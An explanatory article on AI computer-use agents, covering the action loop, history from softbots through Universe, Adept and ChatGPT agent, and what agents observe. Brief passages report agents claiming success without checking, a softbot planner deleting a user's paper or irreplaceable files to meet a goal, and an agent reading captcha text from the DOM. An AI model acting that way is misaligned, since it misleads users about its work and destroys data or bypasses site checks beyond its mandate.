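# AI agents that operate any computer software from natural-language instructions

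## How a program can operate software from an instruction

A computer-control agent is an AI system that carries out instructions in ordinary language by operating software. If a user types "save this spreadsheet as a PDF and email it to Ana", the agent does this through the graphical interface (GUI), which consists of the menus, boxes and buttons that the user would otherwise have operated by hand. Work on such agents goes back at least to OpenAI's Universe in 2016. Since late 2024, agents built around a large pretrained model have usually been called computer-use agents. A pretrained model is a neural network that a developer has already trained for general purposes on vast amounts of data, in this case both text and images. Such a model can read a menu and recognise a paperclip icon before anyone trains it to click.

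### One instruction from start to finish

Suppose the spreadsheet is open in LibreOffice Calc, a free counterpart of Excel, and the same desktop has a mail program. A successful run might go like this:

| Step | What the agent receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Screenshot of the spreadsheet | Clicks the File menu |
| 1 | The open File menu | Clicks "Export As" |
| 2 | A submenu | Clicks "Export Directly as PDF" |
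| 3 | A save dialog proposing the name budget.pdf | Presses Enter |
| 4 | The spreadsheet, looking as it did at step 0 | Clicks the mail program's icon |
| 5 | The inbox | Clicks "Write" |
| 6 | An empty message | Clicks the address field and types "Ana" |
| 7 | One suggested address | Presses Enter, then clicks "Attach" |
| 8 | A file picker | Double-clicks budget.pdf |
| 9 | The message with its attachment | Clicks "Send" |
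| 10 | The inbox again | Opens the Sent folder |
| 11 | The message to Ana at the top of the list | Reports that the task is done |

The model produces only text, some of it in a fixed format that names an action, such as a left click at pixel (512, 742). An ordinary program around the model, called the scaffold, carries out these actions on the computer. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers connecting its Claude models to a desktop, describes the process as a cycle. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of permitted actions, performs the action the model names, and returns the result. It performs the actions inside a virtual machine or container that keeps the agent away from the rest of the system. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes the same cycle, which repeats until the model stops requesting actions.

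The run ends when the model replies with plain text and no action. A model that gets stuck might never do that, so the scaffold also limits the number of rounds. Anthropic's sample code stops after 10 rounds, and a current sample from OpenAI stops after 20. If each row above is one round, Anthropic's limit would end that run before the agent looked in the Sent folder.

Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes skips this last look and assumes its action worked. It advises developers to tell Claude to take a screenshot after each step and judge whether the step succeeded. Some designs make the check compulsory. *ScreenAgent* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives its agent a separate reflecting phase, in which it compares the new screen with what it was trying to do and then chooses to continue, retry or rewrite its plan.

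Calling the model for every click is slow, so current scaffolds also accept several actions at once. Typing an address and then a subject line can safely go in one batch, but clicking a menu entry that has not appeared yet is risky. Later actions usually depend on earlier ones, so Anthropic tells developers to run a batch in order, stop at the first failure and report the remaining actions to the model as not executed.

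### The loop in symbols

Let $q$ be the instruction, $s_t$ the complete state of the computer at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation that the agent receives (a screenshot, say) and $a_t$ the action it takes. The history is everything up to the present observation:

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the choice of action as

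$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, h_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, a rule that gives every possible action a probability in the light of the instruction and the history. The sign $\sim$ means that the agent draws its action from those probabilities, so two runs of one instruction can differ. The computer then moves to a new state and produces a new observation. In the notation of *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of how agents recover from mistakes:

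$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = \Omega(s_{t+1})$$

The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ is the behaviour of the software, and $\Omega$ turns the state into an observation. For an agent that works from screenshots, $\Omega$ draws the display. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of 369 desktop tasks, treats the transition as fixed, so the same action in the same state always gives the same result. Later work mostly treats it as random, which suits a computer where a page may load in one second or in ten.

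A trajectory is the full record of observations and actions in one attempt, here all twelve rows of the table. A reward function scores the trajectory, usually between 0 and 1. OSWorld gives the score only at the end, when the agent issues a DONE or FAIL action or runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments). An agent also receives credit for correctly declaring a task impossible.

Developers can improve $\pi$ in two main ways. In behavioural cloning, they record people at work and train the model to predict the action the person took in the same situation, which means raising $\log \pi(a_t \mid q, h_t)$ over all the recorded steps. *OpenCUA* (2025), an open project that collects such recordings, translates human mouse and keyboard events into the functions the agent will later use. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts, and training makes the actions that led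 to reward more likely. Cloning needs many hours of good human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can work without them, but someone has to write a test for whether a task is finished.

### What the agent receives and what it may do

This set-up is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. It is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" because the agent never sees the full state. In *EvoCUA* (2026), the state includes the condition of every application, the system's settings and other background context, but the agent receives only a single image, a grid of pixels with three colour values each.

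The policy takes the whole of $h_t$ as its input because the current screenshot may not show what the agent has already done. In the example, the screenshots at steps 0 and 4 look the same, but by step 4 the PDF exists. An agent that chose its action from the current screenshot alone would have no reason to act differently at step 4, so it would keep opening the File menu and exporting the file until the scaffold stopped it.

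In practice, agents keep less than the formula specifies, because screenshots fill up a model's limited input. Aggarwal and Welleck keep the text of the interaction but discard the oldest ten screenshots whenever the total reaches twenty. Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, tested a Claude set-up that sent only the three most recent screenshots.

The history also lacks any information that never appeared on the screen. If the address book holds two Anas, the agent has to look through old messages or ask the user to find out which one is meant. Many tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with far longer tasks, have such gaps. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must find an employee's details in an earlier report, notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency in the records.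 *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents struggled most on tasks that depended on this kind of hidden state. In some tasks, the display also changes between the screenshot and the click, so even the visible state is out of date by the time the agent acts.

Besides a screenshot, an agent can receive a structured description of what is on the screen. For a web page, the browser builds the DOM (document object model), which describes every element on the page. A "Post Comment" button, for instance, is an object with its own text and behaviour. The browser then derives an accessibility tree from the DOM. MDN's *Accessibility tree* explains that this tree gives elements such as links a name that a screen reader can announce. web.dev's *The Accessibility Tree* compares it to a web page from the 1990s, with a few images, many links and perhaps a field and a button. Operating systems offer a similar tree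 for desktop programs. An agent that receives the tree can find a button named "Send" without searching the pixels. Some agents also receive the printed output of commands. In *HybridCUA* (2026), each observation pairs a screenshot with the text that the agent's last typed command returned.

The action space is the set of actions an agent can choose from. OSWorld's action space covers everything a mouse and keyboard can do, plus WAIT, DONE and FAIL. Anthropic's current toolset has 17 members, including a zoom that returns part of the screen at full resolution. An agent can't take an action outside its action space, however much it is trained. Xie and colleagues point out that earlier web environments offered clicking and typing but not right-clicking or clicking with the control key held down.

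### Macros, office scripts and API calls

Offices automated clicking long before AI agents. The oldest method records a person's exact mouse movements and replays them. If an update moves "Export As" one line down the menu, the replay clicks whatever is now in the old spot. Robotic process automation (RPA) is the industry that grew out of such recorders. Its scripts refer to interface elements rather than coordinates, so they cope with a button that moves, according to *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025). But reordering buttons or relabelling a menu can still break a script without warning, according to *UFO2* (2025), which presents a rival system for Windows.

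A well-made modern script can keep working when a button moves, although scripts that replay recorded screen coordinates break. In the one direct test here, Průcha and colleagues gave the same three tasks to a script in UiPath, a leading RPA product, and to Claude Sonnet 4. One task was a web form that rearranges its fields every round. The script completed it ten times out of ten. Claude also found the right fields each time, but it never finished because the application around it kept freezing. Scripts fail in situations for which their authors wrote no rule. For example, if budget.pdf already exists and a dialog box appears to confirm overwriting it, a script without a branch for that box gets stuck, whereas an agent receives a picture of the box and can respond.

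On chores that hold still, the scripts won clearly:

| Trial | Task | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Průcha and colleagues | Watch a stock price | 54 s, 10 of 10 runs | 110 s, 9 of 10 runs |
| Průcha and colleagues | Copy data from four invoices | 20 s, 10 of 10 runs | 203 s, 6 of 10 runs |

Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, found the same on a real job, fetching breast-imaging reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal. Their script took 16 seconds per patient and their agent took 207. Each report cost 3 US cents with the script and almost 19 with the agent. The script found all 71 reports in both rounds. The agent missed five in the first round and none a week later, with the same patients and portal. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and by then old model, so a better one might well close the gap in accuracy.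 The gap in speed seems harder to close, since an agent has to call its model repeatedly and a script doesn't.

The agent's advantage was shorter preparation. Writing the UiPath script for the invoices took about four hours, while prompting the agent took 15 minutes. However, the four hours include one spent reading documentation and another lost to a mistake, and the researchers timed each job only once. Neither trial tested the larger potential benefit, which is less upkeep when software changes. The laboratory's portal, for example, kept the same layout throughout.

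The other alternative is to bypass the screen and use an API, a channel through which one program calls another directly. With suitable APIs, the errand for Ana takes two calls, one to convert the file and one to send the message. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, give the example of creating a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar, which takes a single API call, while an agent using the GUI has to open the page, find the date, fill in the fields and click to save. The call is faster and has fewer steps that can fail. But while every program that people use has a GUI, an API call exists only if the software's developers decided to offer it, and Zhang and colleagues note that makers of mobile apps often deliberately restrict outside access.

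Agents that use a graphical interface (GUI) can operate more programs than agents that rely on an API, but they used to perform worse. When Aggarwal and Welleck ran the same Gemini models on four kinds of task through a GUI and through an API with identical functions, the scores differed by at most four points out of 100, and the GUI scored higher on two of the four.

### What "general-purpose" demands

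A general-purpose agent has to work in software it has never seen, follow instructions it was not prepared for, and do both without a connector written for each program. The last requirement rules out much earlier work. In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) observe that agents tended to rely on DOM parsers for the web, accessibility trees on phones and special APIs on the desktop, so an agent built for one setting could not move to another. Their agent takes only screenshots as input, and the same design operates websites, Ubuntu programs and Android apps.

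Detailed instructions can make an agent look more capable in a demonstration than it is. Průcha and colleagues began with simple requests, but after repeated freezes they switched to numbered steps that specified even which button to click. An agent that needs such steps is close to running a macro written in English. Schulz and colleagues likewise wrote their prompt around one portal and gave the agent a tool built to capture the reports. That is sensible engineering for a clinic, but it tests a narrower ability than the errand for Ana, where the user states the result and leaves the agent to choose the steps.

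The hardest condition to verify is that the agent has never seen the software, because a pretrained model may have been trained on thousands of screenshots of any popular program. Aggarwal and Welleck avoided this problem by writing four new applications, including a viewer for moving through 3D scenes and a tool for marking objects in video. They entered one unchanged agent in four research competitions where the entrants are usually specialised systems, and it came first, second, third and sixth. However, the agent received written instructions for each application, and specialised models inside the software did some of the hard work, such as tracing the outline of an object. The researchers had also designed every button for a computer-use agent, which the makers of accounting packages and hospital portals have not yet done.

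## Setting the goal: anything a person can do at a computer

Several research groups have wanted a general-purpose computer-control agent for more than office chores. They thought a system that could do anything a person can do at a computer would be generally intelligent, or at least well on the way. OpenAI made this case in 2016, and a start-up called Adept made it more boldly in 2022. The older idea of using software to test AI began in the early 1990s as an argument against using robots for that purpose.

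### Software robots and help texts

*Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993) responded to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was urging AI researchers to build their field on mobile robots. Etzioni argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for this. He said that an operating system or a database is also a real environment, where experiments cost less and researchers avoid many problems with cameras and wheels that have little to do with planning.

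He advocated "softbots" (software robots). The one his group built for the UNIX operating system was called Rodney, which is also Brooks's first name. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal's *Building Softbots for UNIX* gives examples of its chores, such as compressing, at midnight, every file over 10 megabytes that nobody has changed for a week. Rodney used no screen. It acted by issuing UNIX commands and observed its surroundings by issuing others, such as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. Its planner worked backwards, looking for a command that would achieve the goal and then treating whatever that command required as a new goal. Since no program can start with information about every file, Rodney also ran some commands during planning just to gather it.

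This way of planning could satisfy a goal harmfully. Suppose the user wants Rodney to find the file called core-dump and delete it. Rodney could satisfy the first part by renaming paper.tex to core-dump, and would then delete the paper. Etzioni and colleagues therefore labelled some goals "find-out", which meant the planner had to discover a fact without changing the world to make it true.

By 1994 the group had moved on to the internet. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a design in which the user states what she wants and the softbot decides how to get it. One example is "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". Even a program that understood this sentence would have to work out which Mitchell, which memos, whether to use email or fax, and what to do if Mitchell is out of town. The softbot could look up every Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon with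 one command. It asked the user for help if it found several, or if a search seemed likely to use too many resources. Etzioni and Weld also worried that a softbot told to bring disk use below 90% might delete irreplaceable files. They wanted softbots to refuse destructive changes but had not yet implemented this.

The softbots fell well short of the later goal. They could not take requests in ordinary language, so users filled in forms, which the program translated into formal logic. A person also had to describe each command or internet service to the planner by hand. The UNIX group had done this for more than forty commands, but those descriptions were no help with a program that has only windows and buttons.

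In 2009 a group at MIT worked on both problems. Branavan, Chen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, took 128 articles from Microsoft's help site, written in ordinary English for ordinary users, and trained a program to carry them out in Windows 2000. An average article called for about ten actions. The program received a list of the visible buttons, menus and fields, and it could click any of them or type into them. That gave it some 27 possible actions at each step, and it chose among them with this formula:

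$$p(a \mid s;\theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a')}}$$

Here $s$ is the state of the screen and the program's place in the text, and $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of 4,438 features of a possible action $a$. One feature measures how closely a word in the instruction resembles the label on a button. Training sets the weights $\theta$, and an action whose features have a higher weighted total gets a higher probability.

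The group needed a reward for reinforcement learning, but checking whether an article had fixed the computer's problem proved too hard, so they used a makeshift test. An attempt scored −1 if the next sentence named nothing on the screen, because an earlier step had probably gone wrong. Otherwise, the score rose with the share of words the program had turned into commands and fell with the number of actions.

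| Training signal | Test articles with every action right |
|---|---|
| None (the most common command, applied to the first object named) | 4 of 40 |
| Makeshift reward only | 15 of 40 |
| Makeshift reward, plus correct actions for 20 of the 70 training articles | 19 of 40 |
| Correct actions for all 70 training articles | 21 of 40 |

So training with a crude reward and no demonstrations achieved most of the performance of full supervision. But help articles spell out nearly every click. In a follow-up, *Reading Between the Lines*, Branavan, Zettlemoyer and Barzilay turned to instructions that state a goal and leave out the steps. Their program worked out the missing steps using a model, learned during training, of which commands move the software from one state to another.

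### Universe and World of Bits

The MIT program still depended on Windows for its list of buttons. OpenAI's *Universe*, released in December 2016, let an agent operate a program by looking only at the pixels on the screen and sending key presses and mouse movements.

OpenAI wanted to overcome the narrowness of AI at the time. AlphaGo had defeated the world champion at Go, but it could not play another board game after being told the rules. OpenAI attributed this narrowness partly to training. Each agent started from scratch, tried random actions over tens of millions of trials, and carried none of that experience to its next task. OpenAI's remedy was to train one agent on a wide range of tasks, which it defined as "any task a human can complete with a computer".

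To make a program into a Universe training environment, a developer packed it into a Docker container, a sealed bundle that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Inside the container, a standard remote-desktop (VNC) server sent out pictures of the screen and accepted keyboard and mouse events. The agent connected to this server as a person would to operate a distant PC, and it received its reward through a separate channel. None of this required the program's source code or an API, so in principle it worked as well for a photo editor as for a game.

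The programs also ran in real time, so an agent could not take what the documentation for OpenAI's *Universe* calls "thinking breaks". OpenAI measured its agents' reaction time at about 150 milliseconds over the public internet, against roughly 250 for a person. Its starter agent learned in an hour to score +17 on a version of Pong running at four times normal speed, where scores range from −21 to 21 and people scored −11.

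Rewards were harder to supply than access. OpenAI could read an Atari game's score from the machine's memory, but every Flash game stored its score differently, so it trained an image-recognition network to read the number off the screen. It asked software companies for programs with an on-screen number or some other well-defined objective. A half-finished spreadsheet has no score, which probably helps explain why games dominated the release. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a reward at launch. Managing email and designing buildings were still listed as future uses.

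Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, saw the time it had spent on Universe as a sign that competition in AI would depend on environments and computing power, whereas the common view was that data was the crucial resource. He wrote this in *Issue 19* of his newsletter *Import AI*.

World of Bits, the part of Universe that dealt with web browsers, was meant to let agents read and use the web's enormous store of knowledge in the same form as people do. It began with 80 miniature web pages, whose tasks ranged from clicking a named button to answering a message in a simulated email program. OpenAI compared these to MNIST, the set of handwritten digits on which machine learning researchers traditionally test a new method first. The next step was real websites. In one early environment, an agent received the details of a flight and searched for it on recorded copies of booking sites, so that it would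 not buy real tickets.

The 2017 research paper on World of Bits concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

Five years later, DeepMind took up an extended version of the same exercises. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) hoped to move beyond the exercises towards "controlling computers, in general, as a human would". Their reasons were that an agent using the same keyboard and mouse as a person can learn directly from recordings of people, and that running many computers in parallel is far easier than running many robots. They hoped for a cycle in which agents help users, users report the failures, and the agents improve.

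### ACT-1 and Adept

Adept launched publicly in early 2022 with $65 million in venture capital. Two of its founders, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, came from the Google team that invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. Kahn (2022) interviewed them that summer for *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*. Vaswani said he wanted machines to perform actions for people, not just converse with them. David Luan, the chief executive, described the planned software as a "universal teammate".

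In an early demonstration, a user asked for the name and population of every country in a database and then for a bar chart of the result. The chart was too crowded, so he asked for only the six largest countries. The labels still overlapped, and he wrote that the axis was hard to read. The software tilted the labels, although nobody had told it how to fix them.

On 14 September 2022 Adept presented its first large model, the Action Transformer. The announcement, *ACT-1* (2022), contains the best-known statement of the goal. Adept held that the clearest way to frame general intelligence is as the ability to do "anything a human can do in front of a computer". It argued that training one model to use every existing software tool, API and web app was a practical path to that goal.

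ACT-1 itself had a much narrower reach. It worked through a Chrome browser extension that passed information about the page to the model and carried out the model's clicks, typing and scrolling. The model observed a custom "rendering" of the visible part of the page, which Adept had designed to carry over from one website to another. Its action space consisted of the elements on the page, so it picked a button or a text field rather than a point on the screen. This avoided much of the difficulty of grounding, which means finding the right pixels. However, Humphreys and colleagues had found with a similar action space that an agent limited to page elements can't drag things or click at a particular spot in a drawing.

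Adept's videos showed the model at work on several kinds of task:

- It carried out a high-level request from a single typed command, through a long series of observations and actions.
- In Salesforce, a program for managing customer records, it replaced what might take ten or more clicks with one sentence.
- In a spreadsheet it used general knowledge and worked out from context what the user meant.
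- It combined several programs in one task, and it looked things up online when it lacked a fact.
- After a mistake, it needed one piece of human feedback to correct itself.

Adept published no scores alongside the videos. The videos show that the model completed each task at least once, but not how many attempts it took or how it would do on tasks someone else had picked. Adept had also sped the videos up and acknowledged that the system needed to be faster. The 2009 work on help texts is easier to judge because Branavan and colleagues reported how many of 40 unseen articles their program got right.

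The company then made four predictions for "a few years from now". Most people would operate computers through natural language, and graphical interfaces would seem as archaic as landline phones. Beginners would become power users without training. Manuals, documentation and FAQs would be for models rather than people. AI teammates would speed up breakthroughs in every field, including drug design and engineering.

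The prediction about manuals was the safest, since a program had already learned to follow Microsoft's help pages. The prediction about graphical interfaces fits poorly with Adept's own method, because agents that work by clicking give companies a reason to keep their windows and menus even if fewer people look at them. The prediction about drug design depends much more on a model's knowledge than on how it operates a browser.

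In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan and part of his team at Adept and licensed the company's technology. Luan then led a new Amazon laboratory in San Francisco, which released Nova Act in March 2025. Nova Act is a model with developer tools for building agents that act in a web browser, and it is connected to ACT-1 at least through the people who worked on both.

### General computer control

By 2024, researchers had built many agents on large pretrained models, but most worked in only one setting. In *CRADLE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attributed this to the custom observations and action spaces designed for each environment. They proposed a common setting, general computer control, in which an agent must be able to master any computer task with only the screen and audio as input and only keyboard and mouse actions as output.

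Tan and colleagues include in this definition how long the agent holds a key down and how fast it moves the mouse, because games depend on both. They also list some harder requirements: combining different kinds of input, reasoning and remembering over long tasks, and exploring unfamiliar software to improve without help. Their system, Cradle, took in video of the screen but no sound, so it did not quite meet the definition. It still followed the storyline of the game *Red Dead Redemption 2* through missions lasting 40 minutes, and it operated Chrome and Outlook in the same way. Tan and colleagues compare their aim to that of Universe, which was also meant to turn ordinary games and programs into environments without much work on each.

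| Project | Stated aim | What the agent receives | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni and Weld, 1994 | Satisfy a request using any available internet service | Output of commands | Typed commands |
| OpenAI, 2016 | Train one agent on any task a person can complete with a computer | Screen pixels | Keyboard and mouse |
| Humphreys and colleagues, 2022 | Control computers in general, as a person would | Screen pixels and the DOM | Keyboard and mouse |
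| Adept, 2022 | Do anything a person can do in front of a computer | Custom rendering of a web page | Choice of page elements |
| Tan and colleagues, 2024 | Master any computer task | Screen video (the definition adds audio) | Keyboard and mouse, with timing |

These aims cover both scope and method. The agent should manage every task, and it should do so through the same interface a person uses. A project can easily adopt one requirement without the other. Adept had the most ambitious scope, but its model received a special version of the page and did not use the human interface at all. Tan and colleagues made the human interface part of the definition.

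### "World of Bits 2"

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes it as a combination of the earlier products Operator, which could use websites, and deep research, which gathered information and wrote it up. Three members of the team discussed its origins in an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. One interviewer, Sonya Huang, recalled that in the World of Bits days OpenAI had tried to use reinforcement learning to learn mouse movements but that the problem had been far too open-ended, and she asked what had changed.

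Casey Chu answered that the project had "a very long lineage dating back to 2017 or so", and that the team's code name for the computer-use part was "World of Bits 2". He attributed the difference to scale, guessing that the team had used something like 100,000 times as much computation and training data across pretraining and reinforcement learning. He had also explained that reinforcement learning only works once a model can already complete basic tasks, and that his team had spent two or perhaps three years getting its model to that point.

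A code name shows what a team had in mind, but it isn't evidence that any of the old technology survived. The agents of 2016 mostly began with random actions, whereas ChatGPT agent began with a model that could already read and reason about a web page. The goal, the mouse and keyboard, and the use of trial and error carried over. Separately, DeepMind used an extended set of the miniature web pages. People also took the idea elsewhere, including Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, who are listed in OpenAI's credits for Universe and later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors in computer use.

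### The case for the goal

None of these groups set out its case as a formal argument, but their reasons fit together into one:

1. A single interface (screen, keyboard and mouse) reaches nearly all software.
2. A large share of valuable work passes through software.
3. People already know this interface, so they can demonstrate almost any task.
4. Practice in one program helps in others.

If all four hold, training one agent on this interface is a practical way to build a system that can do a large share of valuable work. Calling that system generally intelligent is a further step, which Adept took by defining the term to include such a system.

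The claim about reach has strong support, since Universe ran Flash games, web pages and *Grand Theft Auto V* through the same remote desktop. But developers who can connect an agent to a program may still need permission to use it. OpenAI got consent from the owners of the Flash games and made agreements with companies such as EA and Valve. An agent that shops or books travel for someone also needs the websites' operators to tolerate it.

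Humphreys and colleagues support the claim about valuable work by pointing out that people use digital devices for billions of hours every day. That figure measures time at the screen, not how much of the world's work an agent could finish entirely on a computer. For example, a nurse who enters a blood pressure reading has done the important part of the job before touching the keyboard, so an agent that could fill in the form would not replace her.

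Demonstrations were valuable, as OpenAI had expected. Behavioural cloning worked on some of OpenAI's browser tasks where reinforcement learning failed because an agent clicking at random almost never succeeded. A person's session was also easy to record by saving the remote-desktop traffic. But to turn the billions of hours that people already spend at their computers into training data, someone has to record them, with the users' consent, and pair each recording with the instruction that the person was following. DeepMind paid 77 people for about 6,300 hours of demonstrations, which covered only the miniature web exercises.

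The argument depends most on transfer from one program to another. Without it, each program would still need its own specialist agent, even with a shared interface. OpenAI knew this in 2016 and promised to release a benchmark for measuring transfer within weeks. Humphreys and colleagues later found that one agent trained on all 104 of their exercises needed less practice on each than agents trained separately. Edward Sun, who worked on ChatGPT agent, reported without giving figures that skills such as research and making slides also reinforced one another, and he gave this as a reason to train a single model.

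### Whether the interface is the hard part

Clicking the boxes is the easy part of filling in a tax return, and Humphreys and colleagues made much the same point about their own work. A useful assistant has to understand what a person intends and turn a stated goal into actions on a device. Their exercises tested mainly the second ability, since each came with a scripted instruction and an exact score. Such exercises leave out the kind of uncertainty found in Etzioni and Weld's request about Mitchell and the budget memos, which is all about people and documents and would remain even if the agent never made a wrong click.

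The objection can go further, because a person at a computer can also write a novel or prove a theorem, and operating the computer is a very small part of that work. On this view, Adept's framing identifies where a general intelligence could demonstrate its abilities, but explains very little about what it consists of or how to build one.

A defender can accept most of this. If difficult tasks of every kind are also done on a computer, an agent has to understand intentions and make plans to succeed at them, so the computer is a good place to test for general intelligence. Adept made a stronger claim, that training a model on actions is a practical path to general intelligence. The record so far favours the objectors on that claim. By Chu's account, OpenAI's agent became trainable only after its model had learned to reason about a page and understand what was on it.

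The interface was never trivial, all the same. Chu's colleague Isa Fulford said that, for some reason, the hardest task for ChatGPT agent was picking a date from a drop-down calendar. (Huang objected that people find this hard too.)

### Screens made for people

A screen shows a page or two at a time because a person can read only so much at once, and programs have menus because people forget commands. A software agent has neither limitation, so making it scroll through a picture of a document it could read in one go seems wasteful. Etzioni's softbots bypassed the screen thirty years ago, and Adept replaced the screen image with a rendering better suited to its model.

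OpenAI's own ChatGPT agent is also evidence against relying on the screen alone. It has a visual browser in which it can click and drag, a text browser for fast reading, and a terminal for running code and calling APIs. These tools share files, so the agent can download something in one and edit it in another. In Sun's example of booking a restaurant, the agent would first search and read in the text browser, then switch to the visual one to look at photographs of the food and check for free tables, which often appear only in a full browser. Fulford called the text browser more efficient and the visual browser more flexible.

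The best argument for working through the screen is that it remains possible when a program has no API. Judging by Aggarwal and Welleck's comparison, doing so now reduces success only slightly, though they allow that efficiency may differ. The objection therefore applies to the method, or at least to using the human interface exclusively. It doesn't affect the scope of the goal, since a person at a computer can also open a terminal.

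### Work that needs a body

The goal excludes physical work, such as cooking a meal or mending a pipe. Etzioni had defended this exclusion by arguing that perception and movement distract from the central problems of AI. Tan and colleagues prefer computers because robots need hardware, are impractical to work with and can fail catastrophically. These are good reasons to begin with software, but they do not show that a system confined to it would be generally intelligent. Anyone who counts skill with physical things as part of intelligence will find Adept's framing too narrow.

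In November 2026 Aggarwal and Welleck replied that a computer-use agent can act in the physical world as it would in any other program, if it can reach that world through a window on the screen. Their entries in the four competitions were based on this idea.

| Task | Measure (each out of 100) | Agent | Best other entry | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the part of a scanned room to handle, such as a drawer's knob | Precision of the marked regions | 25.9 | 21.5 | 1st |
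| Mark the objects in a video that fit a description of their motion | Combined score | 86.7 | 90.8 | 2nd |
| Find a destination by asking a guide for directions | Share of successful attempts | 65.3 | Not reported | 3rd |
| Walk to a described place in a simulated building | Share of attempts ending within three metres | 87.3 | 90.7 | 6th |

This is a strong result for an agent that had no training for these competitions. However, the tasks mostly involve looking, pointing and navigating, which are close to what the agent already does on a screen. The scenes were simulations, scans or recorded video, and the agent did not have to grip objects or keep its balance.

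Aggarwal and Welleck tested movement in a separate experiment, with two simulated robot arms and a gift box. They trained an ordinary vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text, on 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks. They trained π0.5, a model designed for robots, on the same demonstrations. The ordinary model wrote its movements as plain text, much as a computer-use agent writes the coordinates of a click. It succeeded in 56% of attempts on 1,000 new cases, compared with 59% for the robot model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

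That result is good evidence that a general model can learn to control robot arms without special components for producing movements. It is weaker evidence about computer use, because the model learned from robot demonstrations and did not operate the arms through a graphical interface. The method may also be hard to extend to more complicated robots such as humanoids, which have many more motors. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that writing out every movement as text would slow these robots down, so they would still need a more compact format.

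## Choosing what the agent sees and how it acts

Before training a computer-control agent, developers must decide what the model receives at each step and what form its actions take. DeepMind's 2022 agent received a tiny screenshot and a list of the elements on the page, and it pointed at things by choosing a cell in a coarse grid. Today's agents usually receive a much larger screenshot and output the exact coordinates to click, and many can also run code.

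### Screenshots

A screenshot contains the text, icons, colours and layout that a person could see on the display at one moment. Every program with a window can supply one, including games and remote desktops, whose contents reach the user's computer only as pictures. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that warning colours, disabled buttons and layout help an agent recover from errors in ways that plain text does not allow. This is convincing for colour and layout, but a page's code usually also records that a button is disabled.

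A screenshot leaves out anything below the edge of the window or behind another window. It also leaves out movement. One hotel-booking task in *OSWorld 2.0* has a promotional pop-up that drifts around the page. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot, but by the time it clicks, the pop-up has moved.

Screenshots taken inside a browser also miss some drop-down menus. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that the operating system draws these menus outside the area that the browser captures, so the agent opens a menu and gets back a picture without it. The guide recommends using the keyboard, JavaScript or the DOM in such cases.

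The main drawback of a screenshot is lost detail. A 4K display (3840 by 2160) has 8.3 megapixels, but Claude's 4.6 models accept at most 1.15 and Opus 4.7 accepts at most 3.75. A 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K display shrinks to about 5 pixels wide at 1280 by 720, the size Anthropic suggests as a default for the 4.6 models, and to about 11 at Opus 4.7's limit.

Oversized pictures also cause a more basic error. Anthropic's servers shrink them automatically, so the model gives a position in the small picture while the scaffold applies it to the large one. Anthropic calls this the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolution. The remedy is for the scaffold to shrink the picture itself and convert the answer:

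$$x_{\text{screen}} = x_{\text{model}} \times \frac{W_{\text{screen}}}{W_{\text{image}}}$$

If the model gives $x = 400$ in a picture 1280 pixels wide, and the screen is 3840 pixels wide, the scaffold multiplies by three and clicks at $x = 1200$. This also triples any error in the model's answer.

### The DOM and the accessibility tree

The DOM supplies a page's exact text, however small the letters are on screen. DeepMind's program turned the DOM into a list of elements, each with a reference number, its text and position, anything typed into it, and details such as whether a radio button was selected. The list is short for a miniature exercise, but a busy shopping page can have thousands of elements, most of them irrelevant to the task.

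The list can also contain too much. Humphreys and colleagues point out that an agent acting on DOM elements can use one that is not visible. One of their exercises showed a captcha, the distorted lettering that websites use to keep programs out, but the DOM contained the same letters as ordinary text. But a photograph may appear in the DOM only as the address of an image file, and a map or chart may be a single blank rectangle. Software outside the browser usually has no DOM.

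The accessibility tree covers desktop programs too, and it is usually shorter because it leaves out purely decorative elements. Its quality depends on the software's developers. If they did not label an icon, the tree may list a button with no name. A program that draws its own controls, as many games do, may have almost nothing in the tree. For a remote-desktop window, the local tree typically includes the window itself but none of the buttons inside it.

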